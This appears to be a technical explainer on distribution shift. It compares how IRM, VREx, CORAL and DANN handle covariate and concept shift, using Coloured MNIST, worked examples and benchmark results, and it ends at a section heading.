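# How IRM, VREx, CORAL and DANN respond to covariate shift and concept shift in controlled benchmarks

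## Distribution shift and the four methods in outline

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is used on. Most training methods assume that training and test examples come from the same probability distribution. In practice, hospitals use different scanners and photographers work in different countries, so a model with a good test score can fail in a new place. Research on out-of-distribution generalisation looks for training methods that still work under such changes. Four of these methods, IRM, VREx, CORAL and DANN, serve as baselines in most of the field's benchmarks, and their ranking changes from one benchmark to the next.

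*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a network can label nearly every training picture correctly from the landscape alone. But it will then fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. The link between pasture and cows is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

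### Several training environments, one unseen test environment

Researchers keep training data in separate environments, also called domains, which share a task but differ in distribution. Each environment e has its own joint distribution P_e(X,Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Comparing environments can help identify which features have a stable relationship with the label. For example, suppose a set of photographs comes from two countries, and cows stand in pasture 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The relationship between cows and background varies across the countries, while the relationship between cows and animal shape does not. Pooling the photographs without recording their country would hide this difference.

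In domain generalisation, the model trains on labelled data from several environments and is tested on another, from which it has seen neither labels nor inputs. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced the DomainBed benchmark suite, distinguishes this setting from domain adaptation, where unlabelled data from the test environment are available during training. Domain adaptation is the easier problem because the method can use examples of the new inputs.

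Every comparison uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM) as its baseline. The risk of a model f in environment e is its average loss in that environment, R_e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X),Y)], where ℓ measures the error on one example. ERM pools the training examples from all environments and minimises the average loss over the pool, ignoring which environment each example came from. Despite its simplicity, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully implemented ERM reached state-of-the-art accuracy across all seven of their datasets.

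Arjovsky and colleagues set the more ambitious goal of keeping the worst-case risk, max_e R_e(f), low across a large set of environments, only a small part of which is used for training. No method can achieve this for arbitrary environments. Every method has to assume that something stays the same between training and test, and the four methods differ mainly in what they assume.

### Covariate shift, concept shift and label shift

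A joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

The first factor, P(X), gives the frequency of each input, and the second, P(Y|X), gives the probability of each label given the input. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes between training and test while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a hospital's new scanner produces images that look different, but any given image still supports the same diagnosis. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input points to a different label, or to the same label with a different probability. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines both shifts over a set of environments rather than a single pair of distributions.

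Label shift is a change in the class frequencies P(Y), usually with P(X|Y) assumed to stay fixed. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, consider this the more sensible assumption when the label causes the input. For example, more people have influenza in winter, but those who have it cough about as much as they do in summer. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) also changes, because the same cough is stronger evidence of influenza in winter. Label shift therefore does not fit neatly under either covariate shift or concept shift.

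### Coloured MNIST

The standard example of concept shift is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits. They first gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped that label at random in 25% of cases, so even perfect digit recognition can predict the final label only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured images red for final label 1 and green for final label 0, but swapped the colours in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

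The effect is easiest to see in images of a red digit between 0 and 4, where shape and colour indicate different labels. The last two rows below follow from Bayes' rule if the two labels are equally common.

| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with the label | 80% | 90% | 10% |
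| Probability that a red 0–4 has label 1 | 57% | 75% | 4% |
| Share of red 0–4 among all images | 17.5% | 15% | 35% |

In both training environments, the label associated with red is the better guess for a red 3, but at test that guess is almost always wrong. So ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% at test, averaged over ten runs, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test. A network given only grey images, which could not use colour, scored 73.0% at test.

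The 50-point gap that made Coloured MNIST famous needs a qualification. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out that the original IRM and VREx studies both used data from the test environment to choose their final models on this dataset. Such data is not available when the test environment is truly unknown.

The same digits can also be used to test covariate shift. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for graph data, converts MNIST digits into graphs and gives them seven colours unrelated to the label. Five colours appear in training, a sixth in validation and the seventh only at test. The accuracy of ERM fell from about 78% on familiar colours to about 29% on the new one, because the network had not trained on that colour. Colour never predicted the label, so the drop does not come from a misleading correlation that reversed at test.

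In both versions, the training environments give some indication of how the test data will differ. The move from 80% to 90% agreement shows that the relation between colour and digit is unstable, and the five training colours show that colour can vary while the digit stays the same. Gui and colleagues built their splits on this principle because a method that learns from differences between environments can learn to handle only the kinds of difference that appear in training.

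### What the two families compare

IRM and VREx both use labels to measure how well a prediction rule works in each environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Shape meets this requirement because it predicts the label with 75% accuracy in both environments, but colour does not, because its accuracy is 80% in one and 90% in the other. Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) penalises the variance of the losses across environments. A rule based on colour has error rates of 20% and 10%, while a rule based on shape has an error rate of 25% in both environments, so a strong enough penalty favours the shape rule despite its higher training error. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced IRM in July 2019. Krueger and colleagues introduced VREx in 2020, intending it to handle covariate shift as well, which they argued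 IRM does not. Both groups designed their methods for domain generalisation.

CORAL and DANN try to give the features that the network computes from its inputs a similar distribution across environments. They compare these features without using the labels, which enter only through the ordinary classification loss. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, matches covariances, which record how strongly each pair of features varies together. DANN, the domain-adversarial neural network, trains a second classifier to predict which environment an example came from, and adjusts the features until that classifier fails. With five training colours, matching features pushes the network to drop colour from them, and a network that ignores those five colours may well ignore a seventh. On the original Coloured MNIST, there is much less difference between environments for these methods to remove, because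 red and green are equally common in both training environments.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish an invariant predictor, which relies on learned features Φ for which P(Y|Φ) is the same in every environment, from an invariant representation, for which P(Φ) is the same. P(Y|Φ) and P(Φ) are the two factors of the joint distribution, with features in place of raw inputs. A reasonable first guess is that IRM and VREx are the remedy for concept shift and CORAL and DANN the remedy for covariate shift, but whether CORAL and DANN help with covariate shift depends on what they have to align.

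DANN and CORAL were both built for domain adaptation. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, trained a network on labelled images from a source environment and unlabelled images from the target. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, combined that work with a separate 2014 report by Ajakan and colleagues to produce the form of DANN cited in benchmarks. CORAL began as a preprocessing step in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, where Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015) linearly transformed source features that had already been extracted so that their covariance matched that of the target features. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, made the covariance mismatch a loss that a deep network can minimise during training, which is the version used in today's comparisons.

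In DomainBed, methods train without target data, so its versions of CORAL and DANN align the training environments with one another. *Moment Alignment* (2025) describes the same adjustment for most methods of this type. The change weakens the original argument for these methods. Ganin and colleagues relied on a theorem that bounds the error in the target environment by the error in the source, the distance between the two input distributions and some further terms. A method can reduce that distance directly if it has unlabelled target data, but otherwise it can only bring the training environments closer together, which may not bring the unseen one closer. A poor score for DANN in a domain generalisation benchmark is therefore not evidence against using it with unlabelled target data, the setting it was designed for.

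The grouping has lasted. Gui and colleagues list DANN and Deep CORAL as domain adaptation algorithms and IRM and VREx as invariant learning algorithms. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still presents IRM, risk extrapolation and domain-adversarial training as standard approaches.

### Different names for similar shifts

Benchmarks use different names for the two kinds of shift. Ye and colleagues distinguish diversity shift, where the test data contain feature values absent from the training data (or the reverse), from correlation shift, where feature values found in both have a different relation to the label. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses a third set of terms, which *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) adopts.

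| Where the names come from | Mainly the inputs change | Mainly the link to the label changes |
|---|---|---|
| General usage, Gui and colleagues | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
| Ye and colleagues | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
| Wiles and colleagues | Unseen data shift | Spurious correlation |
| Example with coloured digits | A new colour at test | Colour changes its relation to the label |

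The terms in each column are related but not synonymous. Covariate shift includes any change in P(X), even a change in the proportions of familiar inputs. For example, if red digits are rare in training and common at test time, P(X) has changed, but the diversity shift is zero because no new value has appeared. Wiles and colleagues call this case low-data drift.

The terms in the right-hand column do not match exactly either. Concept shift covers every change in P(Y|X), including changes to the labelling rule itself, as when doctors redefine a disease. Correlation shift excludes such changes, because Ye and colleagues assume that the labelling rule is fixed and that only the non-causal features change their relation to the label. They also assume that class frequencies stay constant, so their scheme does not cover label shift. Coloured MNIST is harsher than the setting of Wiles and colleagues,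 because its spurious correlation reverses at test time instead of disappearing.

Covariate shift and concept shift also don't separate cleanly. Gui and colleagues define concept shift with P(X) held constant but acknowledge that their concept splits inevitably change P(X) too. In Coloured MNIST, for example, red digits make up half of the images in every environment, and so do the digits 0 to 4, but red images of the digits 0 to 4 rise from 15% or 17.5% of the images in training to 35% at test.

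Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when the test inputs fall outside the range of the training inputs. If purple appears only at test, for example, no training environment contains a purple 3, so the training data do not determine P(Y|X) for such an image, and we cannot tell from the data whether it has changed. For the seven-colour digits, the claim that P(Y|X) stays the same depends on knowing how Gui and colleagues made the dataset. To address the problem, Chen and Xia pair training inputs with nearby test inputs and measure how far the labels differ within the pairs.

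### The open question

The first guess about the two families has some support. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that, on DomainBed, CORAL fails to capture the shift in Coloured MNIST, which it attributes to feature-based methods neglecting labels, while IRM and VREx do poorly on real photographs. But of DomainBed's seven datasets, only Coloured MNIST has environments that change the relation between image and label, so half of that pattern rests on a single artificial task. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models using 19 methods, including IRM, CORAL and DANN, and found that the best method varied with both the dataset and the shift. Many of the published tables also average only three runs per method. We still need to establish which of the four methods does best under which shift, and how confident we can be that the ranking would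 hold in another set of runs.

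## How IRM and VREx work, and which shifts they can detect

VREx compares losses across the training environments, and IRM compares the classifiers that would work best in each. If a shift leaves the compared quantity unchanged, the penalty is zero and does not move the solution away from ERM's.

### The VREx variance penalty

VREx has the simpler formula. Krueger and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, define its objective as:

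R_VREx(f) = R_1(f) + … + R_m(f) + β · Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f))

Here R_e(f) is again the risk in environment e, and m is the number of training environments. The sum penalizes errors, as in ERM, and the variance term penalizes differences between the risks, with weight β. With β = 0 and environments of equal size, the objective is the same as ERM's. A larger β puts more emphasis on making the risks equal, which can raise the risk in the easiest environment.

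Coloured MNIST illustrates this trade-off. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example treats the error rate as the risk and compares only two predictors, one that uses colour and one that uses shape.

| Predictor | Error, environment 1 | Error, environment 2 | Sum | Variance | VREx objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.30 + 0.0025β |
| Shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

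ERM selects colour because its summed risk is 0.30, compared with 0.50 for shape. VREx selects shape once the penalty on colour, 0.0025β, exceeds the difference of 0.20, which happens when β is above 80. Real networks minimise cross-entropy and can mix the two features, so 80 is not a setting to copy. Averaging the risks instead of summing them would also halve the threshold to 40. But the example shows that useful weights are large because the variance of two similar error rates is very small. Krueger and colleagues searched weights from 100 to 1,000,000.

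The "extrapolation" in the method's name refers to risk beyond the training environments. The colour predictor errs on 10% of images when 10% of the colours are swapped and on 20% when 20% are, so it will err on 90% of the test images, where 90% are swapped. The shape predictor's error stays at 25% however many colours are swapped. VREx equalises the training risks to find a model whose risk would also stay flat under a larger change of the same kind.

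### IRM's two-level objective and the IRMv1 gradient penalty

IRM divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues state the objective as a constrained problem:

minimise R_1(w∘Φ) + … + R_m(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier has a lower risk than w on the features Φ.

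The first line is the total training risk of the combined model w∘Φ. The second requires a single classifier to be optimal in every environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, this means that the average label for a given feature value, E[Y|Φ(X)], must be the same in every environment where that value occurs. This holds for shape in Coloured MNIST but not for colour.

The problem has two levels because checking the constraint means solving a separate optimisation problem in each environment. That is too expensive to repeat at every training step, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which is what benchmarks run under the name IRM:

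minimise over Φ: the sum over e of R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1‖²

Φ now produces the prediction, and w is a single number, held at 1, that multiplies it. The gradient ∇_w measures how the risk in environment e would change if every prediction were scaled up slightly. If the gradient is negative, more confident predictions would lower that risk; if it is positive, more cautious ones would. If it is zero, no rescaling would help. Squaring the gradient penalizes departures from zero in either direction, and λ sets the weight of the penalty against the risk.

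Holding w at 1 prevents training from reducing the penalty without changing any predictions. If training could change both parts, it could shrink Φ and enlarge w to match, which would drive the penalty towards zero. Arjovsky and colleagues also considered a more direct penalty, the distance between w and the best classifier for each environment. But in their linear example this distance jumps at the invariant solution, so gradient descent cannot approach that solution smoothly.

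In a worked example on Coloured MNIST with labels −1 and +1 and squared error, the colour predictor outputs +a for red and −a for green. Its risk is 1 − 2ac + a², where c is the average product of colour and label, and the gradient in IRM's penalty is 2a(a − c). With 20% and 10% of the colours swapped in the two environments, c is 0.6 and 0.8, so a = 0.7 gives the lowest average risk. For the shape predictor, the average product of shape and label is 0.5 in both environments, so the best scale is 0.5 in each.

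| Predictor | Gradient, environment 1 | Gradient, environment 2 | Mean risk | Mean objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, scaled by 0.7 | +0.14 | −0.14 | 0.51 | 0.51 + 0.0196λ |
| Shape, scaled by 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An output of 0.7 is too confident for the first environment and too cautious for the second, and no single scale is right for both. Using shape gives the lower objective when 0.0196λ exceeds 0.24, which requires λ above about 12.

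A network can also reach a zero penalty without learning anything about shape. A model that outputs 0 for every image has zero gradient in every environment, so only its high risk adds to its loss. A network that memorises its training images has near-zero risk in every environment, so the variance and the gradient are also near zero. Krueger and colleagues found that ERM, trained for long enough on Coloured MNIST, reduced both penalties even though its loss included neither. The penalties can therefore only work after the network has learned useful features and before it has memorised the data. In the same experiments, raising the penalty weight after about 100 passes through the data worked best.

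### Why covariate shift leaves IRM with nothing to correct

Under pure covariate shift, P(Y|X) is the same in every environment, so if a network is flexible enough to learn it, the ERM solution is the best possible classifier for all of them and already satisfies IRM's constraint. In the earlier example of hospitals with different scanners, the gradient that IRM penalizes is zero in every hospital under the ideal diagnostic rule, so the penalty does not rule it out, but it does not help find it.

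VREx can still respond, because the risk also depends on how common each input is. Suppose a small network does badly on a rare type of image. Its risk will be higher in the environment that has more of those images, and the variance penalty will push the network to devote more of its capacity to them.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that cannot tell two types of input, A and B, apart and can only choose how often to answer A. Suppose answering B for an A input incurs a loss of 3, answering A for a B input incurs a loss of 1, and A inputs make up 10% of one training environment and 20% of the other. ERM always answers B, with an average loss of 0.3 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. If A inputs rise to 90% at test, its average loss rises to 2.7. A model that answers A three-quarters of the time has an average loss of 0.75 whatever the mix, and VREx approaches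 this model as β grows. However, if the test mix resembles the training mix, ERM has a lower loss.

Another of their examples combines the two shifts. Inputs take the values 0, 1 and 2. The labels for 2 change between environments, while 0 and 1 change only in frequency. Neither IRM nor VREx would learn to predict the label for 2. But IRM would divide the model's capacity between 0 and 1 according to their frequency in training, as ERM does, whereas VREx would divide it equally.

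Because IRM ignores P(X), it can also select the wrong invariant predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two features, each of which has a fixed relation to the label. The first is uninformative in a third of cases in every environment, while the second is uninformative in anything from almost none to almost all cases, depending on the environment. If the second is informative more often in the training data, IRM selects the predictor that uses it, which then does worse in environments where that feature is rarely informative. Of these two predictors, VREx with a large enough β would select the one that uses the first feature, because that predictor's risk is the same in every environment.

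### When IRM beats ERM

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, asked how many training examples each method needs. Under covariate shift, they proved that these numbers are enough to come within ν of the lowest possible risk, with probability at least 1 − δ:

ERM: (8L²/ν²) · log(2|H|/δ)

IRM: the larger of (8L²/ν²) · log(4|H|/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2/δ)

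|H| is the number of candidate models, L and L′ are upper limits on the loss and its gradient, and ε is the amount by which IRM may violate its constraint. When there are many candidate models, the first IRM term is the larger. It differs from the ERM formula only by having a 4 in place of a 2 inside the logarithm, so the two methods need nearly the same amount of data and arrive at the same model.

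The theorem assumes that every environment covers the whole range of possible inputs and that the candidate rules include the correct one. It therefore applies when familiar inputs become more or less common, but not when a colour appears only at test time.

The result is different when the label influences a feature, as it does with colour in Coloured MNIST, or when a hidden factor influences both. Ahuja and colleagues proved for linear and polynomial models that ERM keeps using the spurious feature even with unlimited data. IRM comes within about √ε of the right model with a number of examples that grows as 1/ε², but the number of training environments has to grow as n^p, where n is the number of input dimensions and p is the degree of the polynomial. With 100 inputs and a quadratic relation, that is on the order of 10,000 environments.

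They also built a version of Coloured MNIST with covariate shift only. They coloured digits at random, then kept or discarded each image with a probability that depended on whether its colour matched its label. In the images they kept, colour agreed with the label as often as in the original. But they added no label noise, so shape determines the label completely and P(Y|X) stays the same. The table gives test error, averaged over ten trials.

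| Training images | Covariate shift, ERM | Covariate shift, IRM | Original Coloured MNIST, ERM | Original Coloured MNIST, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3% | 42.8% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| 10,000 | 15.8% | 14.8% | 74.7% | 60.4% |
| 60,000 | 8.2% | 9.6% | 72.0% | 32.8% |

In the covariate-shift version, ERM stopped relying on colour when given more data. Whether ERM or IRM had the lower error depended on the sample size, and the gap at 60,000 images was slightly less than two standard errors. In the original version, more data barely helped ERM but cut IRM's error by more than half. IRM still needed tens of thousands of images to beat ERM, and at 1,000 it was no better. In a further version, where a hidden factor linked colour and label, IRM reached 44.9% error with 60,000 images, which was far better than ERM's 67.6% but not much better than guessing.

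A spurious correlation in the training data is therefore not enough to give IRM an advantage. Colour was equally misleading in both versions, but in the covariate-shift version a network could reduce its training loss further by learning shape, so ERM encouraged it to do so. In the original, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so reducing the training loss encourages the network to rely on colour instead of shape.

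### Adding covariate shift to Coloured MNIST

Krueger and colleagues tested IRM and VREx on data that combined covariate shift and concept shift. They kept the unstable relation between colour and label and added a difference in P(X) between the training environments. A number p controls this difference. At p = 0 the environments do not overlap in the property that was altered, and at p = 0.5 the added difference disappears. With the hyperparameters from the original IRM study and three trials per setting, VREx outperformed IRM in all three variants.

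To check whether poor hyperparameter choices explained the results, they then drew 340 random combinations for each value of p and counted how often each method exceeded 50% test accuracy.

| Variant | What differs between the training environments | p | VREx above chance | IRM above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | Share of digits 0–4 | 0.1 | 4.4% of draws | None |
| Digit imbalance | Share of 1, 2, 6 and 7, with 0 and 5 left out | 0.1 | 23.7% of draws | None |
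| Colour imbalance | Shares of two shades of red and two of green | 0.2 | 2.0% of draws | None |

This is good evidence that IRM performs poorly when the training environments have little in common. The evidence that VREx does too is weaker, though VREx still failed in more than three-quarters of the draws in the variant where it did best, and succeeded in only about seven of 340 in the variant where it did worst. At larger values of p, where the environments overlap more, IRM succeeded in more draws than VREx. The class-imbalance variant also changes the class frequencies, so it mixes in label shift.

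Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a lack of overlap between environments is one reason IRM did not beat ERM in DomainBed. IRM's condition compares the average label only at feature values that occur in more than one environment. In their example, one environment contains bird photographs and another contains bird sketches. If the network represents them in separate regions of its feature space, IRM has little to compare.

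### Unequal noise misleads VREx

VREx penalises any difference in risk between environments, including differences that no model can remove. Suppose the digit labels are noisier in one environment, so that the shape predictor errs on 15% of images in one and 35% in the other, while the colour predictor still errs on 10% and 20%. The errors sum to 0.50 for shape and 0.30 for colour, and their variances are 0.01 and 0.0025. Colour is better on both terms of the objective, so no value of β selects shape.

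IRM fails in this example too, because with two classes, extra label noise changes the average label for a given shape, which breaks IRM's condition. IRM has an advantage in regression, where noise can make the target more variable without changing its average.

The standard case is a chain in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. In its simplest form, Y = X₁ + N_Y and X₂ = Y + N₂, where N_Y and N₂ are random noise with mean zero. A linear model predicts Y as b₁X₁ + b₂X₂, and Krueger and colleagues work out its squared error, which in this case is:

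risk = (b₁ + b₂ − 1)² · Var(X₁) + (1 − b₂)² · Var(N_Y) + b₂² · Var(N₂)

If only the noise in X₂ varies between environments, the risks are equal only when b₂ = 0. The risk is then lowest at b₁ = 1, which gives the causal model. If only the noise in Y varies, the risks are equal only when b₂ = 1, and the risk is then lowest at b₁ = 0. Equalising the risks therefore makes the model predict Y entirely from X₂, which is an effect of Y. The causal model satisfies IRM's condition in both cases, because the average of Y for a given X₁ is X₁ however large the noise.

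Their experiments match the algebra. Over seven trials on a ten-dimensional version of this chain, they measured the squared error in the weights each method gave to the non-causal inputs. When the noise in Y varied, the error was 0.10 for IRM and 19.2 for risk extrapolation. When the noise in X₂ varied instead, both errors were below 0.01. Subtracting the variance of Y from the risk in each environment, to allow for the different noise levels, did not solve the problem.

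VREx therefore needs environments of roughly equal difficulty. If one hospital's diagnoses are less reliable than another's, a strong variance penalty may worsen predictions for the more reliable hospital to bring its error closer to the other's. Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks recover the causal weights of a linear model, given three distinct interventions on every input, but the proof assumes that the noise in Y is the same in every environment.

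### How many environments are enough

The two training environments of Coloured MNIST are enough to expose a single spurious feature, but real photographs have many, such as background, lighting and camera angle. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of d_e other features varies by environment. It proves that when the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM recovers the right predictor if there are more than d_e environments. Otherwise, a predictor that uses the unstable features scores better on IRM's objective.

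A small example shows why. Suppose the greenness and brightness of the background both vary around an average that depends on the animal, with equal noise everywhere. In the first environment, the averages for cows are 1 for greenness and 2 for brightness, and in the second they are 2 and 1. For camels, the signs are reversed. Each measurement's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both. The sum therefore meets IRM's invariance condition, and a classifier based on it has the same risk in both environments, which leaves VREx no difference to penalize. A third environment with averages of 1 and 1 for cows would reveal that the sum is not invariant, because it would average 2 there instead of 3.

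Rosenfeld and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion when the mixture is non-linear. They construct a predictor that ignores the unstable features near the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as d_e grows, so it scores almost the same on the IRM objective as a truly invariant predictor. If the spurious correlations reverse at test time, it is wrong almost every time. They extend both results to penalties on the variance of the risks, which include VREx.

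The non-linear result shows that such a predictor exists, not that training a real network will find it. Even so, it means that a low penalty in training does not guarantee stable behaviour far from the training data. Collecting enough environments to cover all the likely test conditions would restore the guarantee, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM could then be expected to do just as well.

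### Where IRMv1 departs from IRM

Besides the limits above, which apply to the IRM principle, IRMv1 has a weakness of its own. It tests only whether rescaling all the predictions together would lower the loss. Kamath and colleagues reduced Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, to solve IRMv1 and the two-level IRM objective exactly. With Coloured MNIST's original error rates, IRMv1 at very large λ finds the same shape-only predictor as the two-level objective.

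They then made shape the more reliable feature. Shape indicates the wrong label in 10% of cases in both training and test, while colour does so in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments and 90% at test. The table shows how strongly each predictor favours the label that shape indicates, along with the predictor's loss (half the squared error).

| Predictor | Output when colour agrees with shape | Output when colour disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
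|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, two-level objective | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 depends on colour even more than ERM does. Its predictions are too confident when colour and shape agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These two errors cancel in the gradient in each training environment, so the penalty is zero. Adding training environments does not help if colour predicts the wrong label in less than 28% of cases in all of them.

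All three predictors still choose the label that shape indicates, so each is right 90% of the time. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would rank them equally. The failure was also milder in real networks, where IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss over 100 runs on the corresponding images.

Sampling error is another reason very large values of λ are risky. In a finite dataset, even shape will have a slightly different error rate in each environment. Kamath and colleagues simulated this by changing shape's error rate from 25% in each of three environments to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small changes for colour. When the penalty was enforced exactly, the only solution left was to output 0 for every image. A moderate λ tolerates these differences, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

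### From linear models to graphs

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, show how much the success of both methods depends on the structure of the data. They start from a linear model much like the chain above, in which Y depends on X₁ and the environment disturbs X₂. They prove that IRMv1 and VREx can both learn to ignore X₂, and report that this holds under both concept shift and covariate shift. This is consistent with the argument that IRM has nothing to correct under covariate shift, because when X₂ has no relation to the label, using it gives ERM no lasting benefit either.

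Wang and colleagues then move to graphs, where the task is to label each node using its own features and those of its neighbours. In a citation network, for example, a paper's subject may depend on the papers it cites and on the papers those cite. The model has to learn how many steps of neighbours to use as well as which features. Wang and colleagues prove that the two penalties do not determine this choice, since several solutions satisfy the objectives and some of them use the spurious features.

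The experiments used real and synthetic graphs from the GOOD benchmark. The table gives average test accuracy for a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Method | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.7% | 59.6% |
| IRM | 57.6% | 59.5% |
| VREx | 58.5% | 59.8% |

IRM did not beat ERM under either shift. VREx led by 0.7 points under covariate shift, but almost all of that lead came from two of the six test settings, where the standard deviation between runs was 3 to 8 points. With a simpler graph network, the lead fell to 0.1 points.

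According to Wang and colleagues, both penalties fail because they act only on the loss and do not directly constrain the features. When they instead made the features of same-class nodes similar across environments, average accuracy rose to 59.7% under covariate shift and 60.9% under concept shift.

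## How CORAL and DANN work, and which shifts they can detect

CORAL and DANN constrain the features directly, using penalties that ignore the class labels. Both penalties are zero when the features have the same distribution in every domain, even if the relation between the features and the label changes across domains.

### The CORAL loss

For two environments, Sun and Saenko define the CORAL loss as:

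ℓ_CORAL = (1 / 4d²) · ‖C₁ − C₂‖²

Here d is the number of features the network computes for each input, and C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices of those features in the two environments. Each matrix has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. ‖C₁ − C₂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries.

Suppose a network for hospital scans computes two uncorrelated features, one for lesions and one for the brightness of the scan. The lesion feature has a variance of 1 in both hospitals, while brightness has a variance of 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The two covariance matrices differ in only one entry, by 3, so the CORAL loss is 9/16, or about 0.56. Halving the scale of the brightness feature reduces the loss to about 0.04, and removing the feature reduces it to zero.

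Training minimises the classification loss plus λ times the CORAL loss. The classification loss is necessary because a network could reduce the CORAL loss to zero by mapping every input to the same point. Sun and Saenko chose λ so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training. In one of their tests on photographs of office objects, the covariance mismatch grew at least 100 times larger without the CORAL loss than with it, so training on the classification loss alone had made the features more specific to the source environment.

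Covariances do not capture every difference. If the second hospital's scanner adds the same amount of brightness to every scan, the average changes but the covariance does not, so the loss stays at zero. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain that the DomainBed version of CORAL also matches the means, which lets it detect this shift. It can still miss differences in the shape of a distribution. For example, a feature that is always −1 or +1, equally often, has the same mean and variance as a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges this limitation but reports that the method works fairly well in practice.

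### One DANN training step

DANN replaces the fixed formula with a trained classifier. The network has a feature extractor with parameters θ_f, a label classifier with parameters θ_y and a domain classifier with parameters θ_d, which predicts the environment of each example from its features. Ganin and colleagues combine the label loss L_y and the domain loss L_d in one objective:

E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ · L_d(θ_f, θ_d)

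Training minimises E over θ_f and θ_y and maximises it over θ_d. L_d has a minus sign in E, so maximising over θ_d makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible, and minimising over θ_f makes the features as uninformative about the environment as possible.

Suppose that in one training step, the feature extractor receives a scan from hospital 1 that shows the disease, and outputs 1 for both the lesion feature and the brightness feature. The label classifier adds the lesion feature to half the brightness feature, which gives 1.5, or an 82% probability of disease. The domain classifier uses only the brightness feature and assigns hospital 1 a probability of 73%. Both predictions are correct but uncertain, so both losses can still fall.

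Backpropagation then uses the losses to compute how each feature should change. A negative gradient means that increasing the feature would lower the loss. The table uses λ = 1.

| Gradient | Lesion feature | Brightness feature |
|---|---|---|
| From the label loss | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| From the domain loss | 0 | −0.27 |
| From the domain loss, after reversal | 0 | +0.27 |
| Total reaching the feature extractor | −0.18 | +0.18 |

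The reversal happens in a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. In Ganin and Lempitsky's original version, this layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. The update therefore strengthens the lesion feature and weakens the brightness feature, whereas without the reversal it would strengthen both. The domain classifier's parameters receive the ordinary gradient, so it gets better at recognising hospital 1 by its brightness, and the feature extractor has to remove more of that information in later steps.

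If training succeeds, the domain classifier can only guess. Ganin and colleagues relate this to a distance between two environments, 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a classifier trained to separate them. The distance is 2 if the classifier is always right and 0 if it is right half the time. Their theoretical argument requires the domain classifier to be at least as flexible as the label classifier. Otherwise, the features could still differ between environments in ways that affect the predictions but the domain classifier cannot detect.

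### Aligning the training environments with one another

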